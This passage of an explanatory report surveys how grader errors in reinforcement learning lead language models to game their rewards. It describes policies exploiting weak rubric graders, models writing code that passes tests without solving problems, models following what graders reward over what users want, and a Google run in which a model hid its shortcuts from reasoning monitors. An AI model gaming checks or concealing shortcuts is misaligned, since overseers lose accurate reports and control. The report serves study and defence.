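The test costs less than $7 to run, while Feng and colleagues estimate that the same number of human comparisons would cost about $82,000. Across 13 models, its results correlated strongly (0.79 to 0.89) with error rates on two benchmarks with reference labels. In the test, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most consistent judge, gave conflicting verdicts on 7% of pairs when the six answers came from models of very different ability, but on 25% when they all came from the same model. This weakness matters for RL, where a grader has to compare similar responses from one policy. Having a judge write its criteria once for each question, before comparing any answers, reduced conflicting verdicts by 16%.

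People gave conflicting verdicts on 33% of the harder pairs. Feng and colleagues showed the two orders of each pair to different people, so this figure includes disagreement between people, while the figure for a model measures only its disagreement with itself. The 33% is therefore weak evidence that people are less reliable than the best model judges.

The more serious problem is that consistency sets only a minimum for the number of errors. On the harder questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have had to change about 4 of its 30 verdicts per question to make them consistent, so at least 14% were wrong if the answers have a true ranking. The real figure could be much higher, because a judge that always chose the longer answer would be consistent and get a perfect score. SAGE scores correlate with results on labelled benchmarks, but this doesn't solve the problem, since stronger models tend to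 be both more consistent and more accurate. A developer choosing between two strong judges still needs to know about the errors they make consistently. SAGE can be used to reject bad judges without human labels, which can then be used to check the rest.

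## Rubric graders used as the reward in training

An audit measures a grader's mistakes on a fixed set of responses. When the same grader supplies the reward in RL, the policy keeps generating new responses, and training makes the kinds that score well more common. A kind of bad response that the grader wrongly scores highly may therefore be rare in the audit but very common by the end of training.

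### How a style can earn more than a better answer

Suppose a grader passes or fails each response, and a response is good with probability *q*. The formula for the share of responses that a grader passes also gives the average reward:

expected reward = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × *q*

The hypothetical grader from the start of the report has a true positive rate of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.39. A response that is good with probability 0.7 earns an average reward of about 0.75, and one that is good with probability 0.5 earns about 0.65. A perfect grader would give them averages of 0.7 and 0.5. The grader's errors halve the difference, but the better response still earns more on average. It would earn more under any grader that passes good responses more often than bad ones, as long as the grader's errors don't depend on any other feature of the response.

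*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses how grader errors affect RL methods that compare each response with others to the same prompt. Because these methods subtract the group's average reward, the training signal depends on TPR − FPR, the share of good responses the grader accepts minus the share of bad responses it accepts. If this difference is positive, bad responses gradually disappear. If it is zero, the policy learns nothing, and if it is negative, bad responses take over. In this idealised model, a noisier grader slows learning but doesn't change where it ends, as long as the difference stays positive. Rad and colleagues also trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python code with different amounts of random grading error, and learning changed direction when the difference was about zero.

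Suppose the grader's false positive rate rises to 0.80 for responses written in a confident style. A response in that style with only a 0.4 chance of being good earns 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.4 = 0.84. That is more than the 0.75 earned by the plain response, which is half as likely to be bad. A plain response would have to be good about 88% of the time to earn as much. Once most responses use the style, the grader also becomes much less useful, because it passes 90% of the good ones and 80% of the bad ones. An audit that found an overall false positive rate of 0.39 would not reveal this problem if few of the audited responses used the style.

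### Training with a weaker and a stronger grader

In May 2026, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI tested training with real graders in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small general model, separately on 12,519 medical prompts and 19,806 science prompts. Each prompt had its own rubric. They ran each experiment once with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and once with GPT-OSS-120B, which costs more to run.

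A panel of three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, judged the same criteria but never supplied the reward. Every 25 training steps, the researchers had the policy answer 300 test prompts. They took the criteria that the training grader credited at this check but not at the previous one, and calculated the share, weighted by points, that all three panel models rejected. If the newly credited criteria were worth 20 points and the whole panel rejected criteria worth 8 of them, the share of wrong credits would be 40%. The measure is cautious because a criterion that even one panel model accepted did not count as wrong.

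| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine: agreement with the panel's majority before training | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Medicine: newly credited criteria that were wrong | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science: agreement with the panel's majority before training | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| Science: newly credited criteria that were wrong | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

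With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's scores improved much less and then levelled off. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with larger policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the share of wrong credits again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

A grader with 92% agreement can still be wrong about 15–28% of new credits, partly because the measure leaves out criteria the grader had already credited, and those credits are probably more reliable. The policy also writes a new response at each check, so some credits are new only because the wording changed. A steady share of wrong credits therefore doesn't show that the policy is learning to exploit the grader. The rise in that share under GPT-4o-mini is much stronger evidence of exploitation.

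The panel can also be wrong. Its members had macro F1 scores of 0.79 to 0.81 against about 3,200 expert labels in each subject. On the same test, GPT-4o-mini scored about 0.75 and GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger training grader, scored 0.80. GPT-OSS-120B matched the experts as well as the panel's members did, so some of its apparent mistakes may be errors by the panel.

As a separate check, Mahmoud and colleagues tested the medical policies on HealthBench, with GPT-4.1 as the grader. The policy trained with the weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. It lost a quarter of its gain but still scored higher than before training. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.319 at step 350 and finished at 0.316. The researchers trained only one policy in each setting, so the exact turning points could differ in another run.

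The two graders made similar kinds of mistakes, though GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many. In 36% of 53,447 wrong credits, the response met only part of the criterion. In the twisted ankle example, a grader would make this mistake if it credited "explains how to apply ice and for how long" when the response never mentions time. In another 35%, the grader credited something that the response had only implied or left unsupported. In the remaining 29%, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic instead of the specific point. These proportions hardly changed during training.

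### When a correct grader rewards a worse answer

A better grader can't make up for a rubric that leaves out something important. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel models compare the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B to the model it started from. The panel models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they rated the answers without rubrics.

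On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained policy's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. They also became 2.8 times as long. This fits the rubrics' weighting, about 90% of which rewarded a response for including something, while less than 9% concerned errors or things to avoid. Listing facts that an answer should mention is much easier than anticipating every false or irrelevant statement that it might add.

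The comparison without rubrics had its own bias. Its judges had instructions to score conciseness and pay special attention to false claims, so judges with other instructions might have rated the long answers higher. But the loss of factual correctness is hard to dismiss as a matter of taste. HealthBench scores could easily fail to reflect it, since 76% of the weight in the benchmark's criteria also rewards answers for including content. This may be why the policy's HealthBench score rose while judges without a rubric rated its answers as worse.

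The stronger grader, GPT-OSS-120B, still helped. In medicine, overall quality without a rubric fell by 0.95 points with GPT-OSS-120B, compared with 2.26 with GPT-4o-mini. In science, it fell by 0.31 points with GPT-OSS-120B and 1.65 with GPT-4o-mini.

### How much random error training tolerates

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), however, found in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* that training tolerated many errors that they deliberately added to an accurate grader. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems, each with three tests, and evaluated it on 90 other problems, with no errors added to the grading. During training, they sometimes swapped pass and fail on every test for all the responses to a prompt.

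| Chance of reversing a prompt's results | Loss compared with training without added errors |
|---|---|
| 5–20% | Less than 1 point |
| 25% | 1.4 points |
| 30% | 2.0 points |
| 40% or more | A substantial drop |

These are average losses from a baseline score of 0.890, and they are uncertain. At 20%, for example, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

The researchers drew this noise at random each time a prompt came up, so the policy could not cause or avoid errors. The noise was also unusually mild. Reversing all the results for a prompt reverses its training signal, but the correct signal is still more common if the chance of a reversal, *p*, is below 0.5. The average signal is (1 − *p*) − *p* = 1 − 2*p* times the original, which is 60% of it at *p* = 0.2 and zero at *p* = 0.5. Reversing the results of individual responses instead can change which response in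 the group looks best. At a rate of only 10%, this lowered the best score from 0.900 to 0.864, although each score with noise comes from just two runs.

Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with language models that predicted whether the code would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter model as the grader, the policy's best score was 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter model, the policy peaked at 0.704 early in training and then declined to 0.652, while the scores the grader gave it kept rising. Both graders recognised more than 90% of the code that passed the tests, but the smaller one was more likely to accept code that failed. There was only one run with each grader, so it isn't clear which of their differences mattered most. Still, the pattern with the smaller grader looks much more like the GPT-4o-mini runs than like random noise. The study therefore supports using graders with a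 moderate amount of random error, but it doesn't show that a grader with a consistent weakness is good enough, and Plesner and colleagues themselves rule out that conclusion.

### Which systematic errors do damage

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, added systematic errors to an otherwise perfect grader. They trained small models to add and subtract decimals, and correct rewards raised accuracy from about 20% to 90%. Random errors mostly slowed learning, even when the grader failed half of the correct answers or passed half of the wrong ones.

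Systematic false negatives also mostly caused delays, because the policy could learn to avoid them. In an extreme example, the grader marked every correct answer written in English as wrong, and a Qwen model switched to answering in Chinese, then learned the arithmetic.

Systematic false positives did much more damage. When the grader accepted answers that were close but wrong, its false positive rate rose to nearly 100% within about 50 steps. Almost every response then got the same reward, so the rewards did not train the policy to be more precise. In other runs, the grader passed any response that contained a particular word. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports accuracies of 85.6% with correct rewards, 64.3% when one word earned the reward and 0.6% when another did.

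The two words had such different effects because they came with different habits. The first was a polite opening that fitted easily in front of ordinary working, while the second led the policy to write code-like text and make up the result of running it. Egashira and colleagues measure whether a feature goes with better or worse answers by taking all the responses that have it and averaging how far their true rewards are above or below those of other responses to the same prompts. Rewarding a feature that is common at the start tends to make accuracy collapse if the feature goes with worse answers, or level off too early if it goes with better ones. Rare features that go with worse answers usually fade before the policy can exploit them.

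A grader's error rate before training can be misleading. In one test, Egashira and colleagues halved the range of wrong answers that a grader accepted, leaving only those on one side of the correct value. The changed grader made fewer mistakes at the start, but training with it produced worse policies, probably because they learned to guess consistently too high or too low.

Gupta and Joshi survey the wider literature and similarly conclude that how often an error occurs at first matters less than whether a policy can find and repeat it. Some systematic errors are fairly harmless by this standard. In one case they cite, incomplete software tests inflated the training reward by about 8 points but didn't reduce accuracy on new problems. The evidence is narrow, however. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

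### Screening a grader before training

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run that collapsed because the LLM judge rewarded answers with almost no content. Developers can test for known weaknesses like this before training, but even a complete list of what fools a grader doesn't show which weakness a particular policy will learn to exploit.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, a study from November 2026, predict this from two measurements. They sample the policy to see how often it produces each kind of bad response, and test how often the grader accepts that kind:

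exposure = responses per training step × share showing the pattern × false positive rate for the pattern

Suppose a policy writes 256 responses per step. If 3% of them show a pattern that the grader wrongly accepts 60% of the time, the policy gets about 4.6 undeserved rewards per step. If the grader wrongly accepts another pattern 90% of the time, but only 0.3% of responses show it, the policy gets about 0.7. The first pattern is more urgent to fix, even though the grader is better at rejecting it.

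Lyu and colleagues tested 14 known patterns with seven graders in 36 main training runs. The policy exploited a pattern in 12 of the runs. The first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest false positive rate in only six. A grader's accuracy on normal answers was a poor guide to whether it could be exploited. Of two related graders, the more accurate one was exploitable in all three runs on hard problems, while the other was exploitable in one.

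All the exploitation happened on hard problems. When most responses to a prompt fail, training strongly reinforces a bad response that the grader wrongly accepts, because few others in its group earn the reward. On easy problems, many correct responses also earn the reward, so training reinforces the bad one less. Lyu and colleagues calculate that an accepted bad response had about 2.6 times as much influence on training when the problem was hard as when it was easy.

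The prediction has only been shown to work under favourable conditions. The patterns appeared in only 19 of 174,760 responses from the original policy, so the researchers had to add them through finetuning. Without the finetuning, the policy didn't exploit any of them in 300 training steps. Real policies can also pick up such patterns from finetuning data, but they may discover weaknesses that nobody has listed. Exposure also predicts only the first pattern that a policy exploits. In several runs, another pattern that the grader accepted more often later replaced it.

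### Detecting a problem during training

It is hard to test a warning system on ordinary training runs, because nobody knows exactly when a policy began to exploit its grader. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solved this in June 2026 by planting a known bias. One LLM judge gave the usual rubric score, and another added a bonus if the response had a chosen feature:

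training reward = rubric score + 0.5 × bonus, where the bonus is 1 or 0

The features included self-praise and a particular layout. The researchers recorded the rubric score separately from the training reward, so they could see when the two began to diverge. They dated the start of exploitation to the point where this gap had grown and the feature had become common among high-scoring responses.

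The experiments covered four biases on each of two tasks, instruction following and HealthBench. The policy exploited six of the eight combinations during training, starting between step 68 and step 478. Exploitation generally began sooner if the rewarded feature already tended to appear in good responses. In the HealthBench run with a bonus for self-praise, the policy's final score was 36.1, compared with 47.4 after training without the bonus and 42.8 before training.

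Wang and colleagues then built a detection agent, a language model that can search training records and run calculations on them. It had access to the prompts, rubrics, responses and total scores, but not the separate bonus. It compared early and late responses, looked for features that had become more common, and narrowed down when the change began. The best version detected the problem in all six runs, and its estimate of when the problem began was off by an average of 20 steps. Simpler monitors that judged the responses from each step separately missed the problem in three of the six runs. A habit such as self-praise may look harmless in one response, and becomes suspicious only when it spreads. The comparison covered only runs with a single planted bias that the policy had exploited, so it doesn't show how often the agent would raise false alarms or how well it would separate several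 biases.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning sign that needs neither a panel nor a detection agent. They have the policy write responses with the rubric in its prompt, then compare how likely it is to write those responses with and without the rubric. As the policy learns to satisfy the rubrics, the two probabilities move closer together. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the probabilities stopped converging partway through training, within 100 steps of the point where the panel's scores peaked. The training reward was still rising then, so it gave no reason to stop. But this method treats the rubric as the goal, so it can't detect a bad rubric. With GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, the probabilities kept converging until the end of training, even though judges without a rubric preferred the original model.

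Occasional correct rewards can limit the damage from a faulty grader as well as reveal it. In the arithmetic experiments, Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty grader with a perfect one at regular intervals. When they did this every tenth step, training that would otherwise have plateaued early was only delayed, but preventing a collapse took a perfect grader every second step. That would be very expensive for open-ended questions, where the best available grader is a panel or a group of experts.

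### Testing whether a model follows the grader or the user

All these checks look for a particular flaw that the policy has learned to exploit. A model could also learn a more general strategy of working out what its grader rewards and doing that. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published a test for this in July 2026. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) finetune two copies of a model on invented articles and papers. For one copy, the documents indicate that graders reward one way of writing a Python loop while users prefer another. The documents for the other copy swap the two ways. Both copies then do the same programming tasks.

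grader gap = how often the first copy uses the first style − how often the second copy uses it

Suppose the first copy uses that style in 70% of its programs and the second copy in 25%. The 45-point gap means that the model tends to follow the grader. A model that followed the user would have a negative gap. The grader's and the user's preferences must conflict in this test because a model that had read only about the grader's preference might assume that users shared it.

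Højmark and colleagues applied the test to several stages of an RL run for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, before any safety training. The grader gap tended to grow as training went on. When the documents described a conflict between users and the developer instead, with no grader involved, the gaps stayed small. To check that the test measures what it should, the researchers also ran it on a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained to exploit its rewards. That version had a grader gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

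They found a similar effect on honesty. In one test, a model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that it can't finish the task without it. Whether the documents had indicated that graders reward honesty or finishing the task affected the late-stage model's honesty far more than the early-stage model's. If a model behaves this way, a good score on an honesty test may only show that it expected the test to reward honesty. The growth in the grader gap was measured in a single training run of an older model, so it doesn't show how strongly current released models follow their graders.

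## OpenAI's creature words and the scoring error behind them

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, published on 29 April 2026, describes how the company traced ChatGPT's odd habit of mentioning goblins to the reward behind it. Researchers who study faulty rewards in experiments usually know where to look, because they planted the fault or chose a weak grader on purpose. OpenAI had to work backwards from the behaviour of its released models.

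Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models developed a small but growing habit of using goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. An answer to the cook in the rice example might have called the simmering time "the little goblin in this recipe".

### From a word count to a reward

In November 2025, users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked its responses for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" in a few responses asked for the check to include them. Since the launch, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. These increases are relative, so if a word had appeared in one response in 10,000, a 175% rise would bring that to 2.75 in 10,000. OpenAI wasn't especially alarmed at the time.

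GPT-5.4 brought a bigger increase in March 2026. Gizmodo reports that some users complained of seeing the word in "almost every conversation". This time, OpenAI found that the mentions were concentrated in "Nerdy", a personality that users could select. Its system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation) told the model to be a playful mentor and "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of mentions of "goblin", which is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

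As OpenAI points out, a general internet trend would have spread more evenly. But the concentration doesn't show that training was at fault, because a prompt that asks for playful language may produce some creatures anyway, and people who choose a nerdy assistant may talk more about fantasy games. OpenAI therefore used Codex, its coding tool, to examine responses that its models had written during RL. For each task, it compared the rewards of responses that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with the rewards of those that didn't:

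uplift = average reward with a creature word − average reward without one

Suppose a policy writes eight responses to a task. If the three that mention goblins have an average reward of 0.72 and the other five average 0.66, the uplift is 0.06. The reward OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, with a positive uplift in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

OpenAI doesn't give the size of the uplift or the number of datasets. The smallest number of datasets that yields 76.2% is 21, with a positive uplift in 16. If creature words made no difference and each dataset was equally likely to go either way, 16 or more of the 21 would show a positive uplift about 1% of the time. The evidence is weaker than that 1% suggests, because OpenAI singled out this reward for looking unusual, but chance is still an unlikely explanation.

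It is harder to tell what in the responses raised the reward. OpenAI doesn't explain how it built the reward, which could have been a trained reward model, a prompted language model or something else. Responses with goblins were probably more playful in other ways too, and the reward was supposed to favour playfulness. Replacing "goblin" with a plain word such as "problem" and scoring both versions would help separate the two, but OpenAI doesn't report doing this. The policy could pick up the habit whether the reward favoured the word itself or the playfulness that came with it.

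### How the habit spread beyond Nerdy

OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet a third of the goblin mentions appeared in other responses. To find out why, OpenAI tracked the rate of mentions during training, with and without the prompt. Both rates grew by nearly the same proportion. For example, if the rate with the prompt tripled from 2% to 6%, the rate without it might have tripled from 0.03% to 0.09%, so most mentions could still be in Nerdy responses. OpenAI infers that the habit transferred from the Nerdy training. This is probably right, but OpenAI doesn't describe a run without the Nerdy reward, so something else in training could have raised both rates.

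OpenAI also describes a loop that can carry such a habit into later training, including the training of the next model.

| Step | Evidence from OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Training rewards a playful style | OpenAI designed the reward for this purpose |
| Some highly rewarded responses contain a creature word | Such responses scored higher in 76.2% of datasets |
| The policy uses creature words more often | Mentions rose during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt |
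| Some of the policy's responses enter the supervised finetuning data | GPT-5.5's finetuning data had many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" |
| The next model starts with the habit | GPT-5.5 used the words more than GPT-5.4, although it never launched with Nerdy |

The last two steps rely most on inference. OpenAI doesn't say what share of the finetuning examples contained the words, or how many of those examples came from Nerdy training. GPT-5.5 also started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the faulty reward may still have been in use and could have raised the rate even without the finetuning data. Finetuning one copy of the model with these examples and another without them would show how much they raised the rate.

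A calculation shows how the loop could work. Suppose 1% of a model's responses contain a creature word, and the developer keeps these responses as finetuning examples 1.5 times as often as others. About 1.5% of the examples will then contain one. If each new model reproduces the rate in its examples and the selection stays the same, the share reaches 3.3% after three rounds and 7.1% after five. If the developer then stops favoring these responses, the share stays at 7.1%, because each new model still learns from the previous one's responses. The developer may therefore need to filter creature words out of the data as well as remove the reward for them.

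Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, studied how habits spread from one prompt to another. They finetuned small open models on answers that included the word "goblin", always under the same system prompt, then counted how often the word appeared under other prompts. They did the same with three other behaviours, including flattery, and used 15 training prompts in all.

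narrowness = rate under the training prompt − average rate under other prompts

After training under "You are a helpful assistant", Llama 3.1 8B mentioned goblins in 60.1% of answers under that prompt and 50.5% under others, a gap, or narrowness, of only 9.6 points. When the training prompt described a playful mentor, much like Nerdy, narrowness was 61.9 points. In general, habits spread further when the training prompt put the model in an internal state close to its default, the state it has with no added system prompt. Narrowness correlated with distance from that default at 0.72 for one model and 0.59 for the other.

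The playful mentor result seems to conflict with OpenAI's account, since it suggests that a habit learned under such a distinctive prompt should mostly stay limited to that prompt. A model's earlier training may explain the difference. When Zhao and colleagues first taught a model to mention goblins without a system prompt, then continued the training under a different prompt, average narrowness fell from 63.5 to 4.8 points. Part of that drop is expected, because the first round had already taught the model to mention goblins everywhere. But the first round also made the effects of later flattery training spread more widely, reducing its narrowness from 20.7 to 7.4. If the ordinary finetuning data of OpenAI's models already contained goblins, the effects of later Nerdy training might have spread more easily too. The percentages don't carry over to ChatGPT, because training a model to imitate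 examples full of goblins affects it much more strongly than giving goblin mentions a somewhat higher reward.

### Why ordinary checks missed it

Many faults in a new model lower a test score or make a training metric jump, which points developers to a particular change, but the model's mentions of goblins did neither. OpenAI notes that a single "little goblin" could be harmless or even charming, and a rater choosing between two good answers might reasonably prefer the one that had it.

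*Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a verbal tic as a recurring expression that has little to do with what the context requires. Like the self-praise that researchers planted in the HealthBench run, a tic stands out only across many responses or in a long conversation. Preference labels, scores and rubric checks usually cover one response or one pair at a time, so even a careful rater cannot record that a phrase has become too common.

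Reading a modest number of responses is also an unreliable way to detect a rise in a rare word. If one response in 1,000 mentions a goblin, a tester who reads 200 has an 82% chance of seeing none. If that rate rises by 175%, the chance is still 58%. A program can search millions of responses, but someone has to choose which words to count, and "goblin" was on the list in November because a researcher happened to notice it. OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update had also passed its usual tests, but that problem was obvious within days.

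A raw count can also mislead. When OpenAI looked for related words, it found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were part of the same habit, but that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. Wu and colleagues recommend measuring both the share of responses that contain a pattern and the share in which an annotator finds it unnecessary or inappropriate. Suppose 200 of 10,000 responses mention frogs, and 190 of those answer questions about ponds or pets. The first rate is 2% and the second is 0.1%. For goblins in ChatGPT, the two rates would presumably have been much closer.

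### Repairing the model and its training

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March. It also removed the reward that favoured creature words and filtered training data that contained them. Retiring Nerdy had the quickest effect. If its former users then saw goblins mentioned as rarely as everyone else did, mentions would have fallen by about 66% without any change to the model's weights. OpenAI recorded a drop for GPT-5.4 Thinking and attributes it to Nerdy's retirement.

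The changes to the reward and data came too late for GPT-5.5, which was already in training. OpenAI employees noticed the model mentioning goblins as soon as they began testing it in Codex, so the company added an instruction to the tool's prompt. This suppresses the habit but doesn't remove it from the model. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the instruction bans mentions of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and all other animals or creatures unless they are clearly relevant to the user's question. OpenAI published a command that removes the instruction for users who want the creatures back.

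Some readers criticised OpenAI's repairs as superficial. They argued that the deeper problem was a training process the company didn't understand well, and that it might not get the chance to undo a similar mistake in a far more capable system. The charge of superficiality fits the Codex instruction best. Wu and colleagues warn that banning words can change a model's wording without changing its judgements. But the charge is unfair to the removal of the reward, which addressed the cause OpenAI had identified. The data filter is harder to judge. It removes creature words, but if the reward favoured whimsical metaphors in general, the finetuning data may contain others that nobody has thought to look for.

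OpenAI says the investigation gave its researchers new tools for auditing a model's behaviour, but its post includes no results from a model trained after the repairs. Wu and colleagues reviewed the company's September 2026 notes on how its newer models write and found goals and selected examples, but no overall rate of verbal tics. Outsiders therefore have a hard time telling how well the repairs worked.

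Zhao and colleagues tested a repair that limits how far a habit spreads, whatever the habit is. They add a penalty to the usual training loss:

loss = usual loss under the training prompt + *D*(original model, new model), both under the default prompt

*D*, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model has drifted from the original under the default prompt only. It is otherwise much like the penalty in OpenAI's summarisation project. Training therefore penalises changes to the model's default behaviour but not changes under the training prompt. With this penalty, Llama's rate of goblins under other prompts fell from 50.5% to 6.1%, while its rate under the training prompt rose slightly, from 60.1% to 64.0%.

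They also tried a version of the penalty in RL, training a small Qwen model on coding problems with a faulty grader that accepted any test function the model wrote, as long as it ran without an error. After ordinary RL, the model exploited this flaw in 49.8% of responses under the training prompt and 53.6% under a prompt that forbade it. With the penalty, the rate was at most 0.2% under every prompt they tested, including the training prompt. Under the training prompt, 44.2% of the model's solutions were correct with the penalty, compared with 45.4% after ordinary RL and 38.0% before training.

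This approach doesn't require the developer to know about the fault in advance, which would be useful for a fault as unexpected as the goblins. But exploiting the grader was a drastic change from the original model, which almost never did it. A slight increase in creature metaphors would incur a much smaller penalty, and Zhao and colleagues didn't test the method on a habit that RL had only mildly encouraged.

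Better ways to trace a habit to its cause would also help. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common during RL. OpenAI did a narrower version of this when it compared rewards with and without creature words, a single trait that people had already noticed.

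### Google's penalty on written reasoning

Google reported a different kind of scoring error in October 2026. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) explains that Google had a penalty for taking shortcuts and accidentally applied it to a model's written reasoning. A shortcut is a way to earn the reward without doing the task properly, such as writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem. Developers read a model's reasoning partly to catch such shortcuts.

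Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) estimates the effect from a small training run that wasn't part of any production model (quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*). Over the run, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

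If those features are a good guide to the number of shortcuts, there were 126 shortcuts by the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned shortcuts rose from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones fell only from 89 to 80. A developer who counted only the tell-tale terms would have thought the penalty was working. OpenAI could suppress the word "goblin" without this risk because the word itself annoyed people. Words that reveal a shortcut are evidence of a fault, so suppressing them makes the fault harder to find.

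Google also looked at a comparable run in which the reasoning was hidden, presumably from the grader. Discussion of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline in the first one. OpenAI's account of the goblins includes no such comparison. Dragan and Popa give Google's result as an example of why the company doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.
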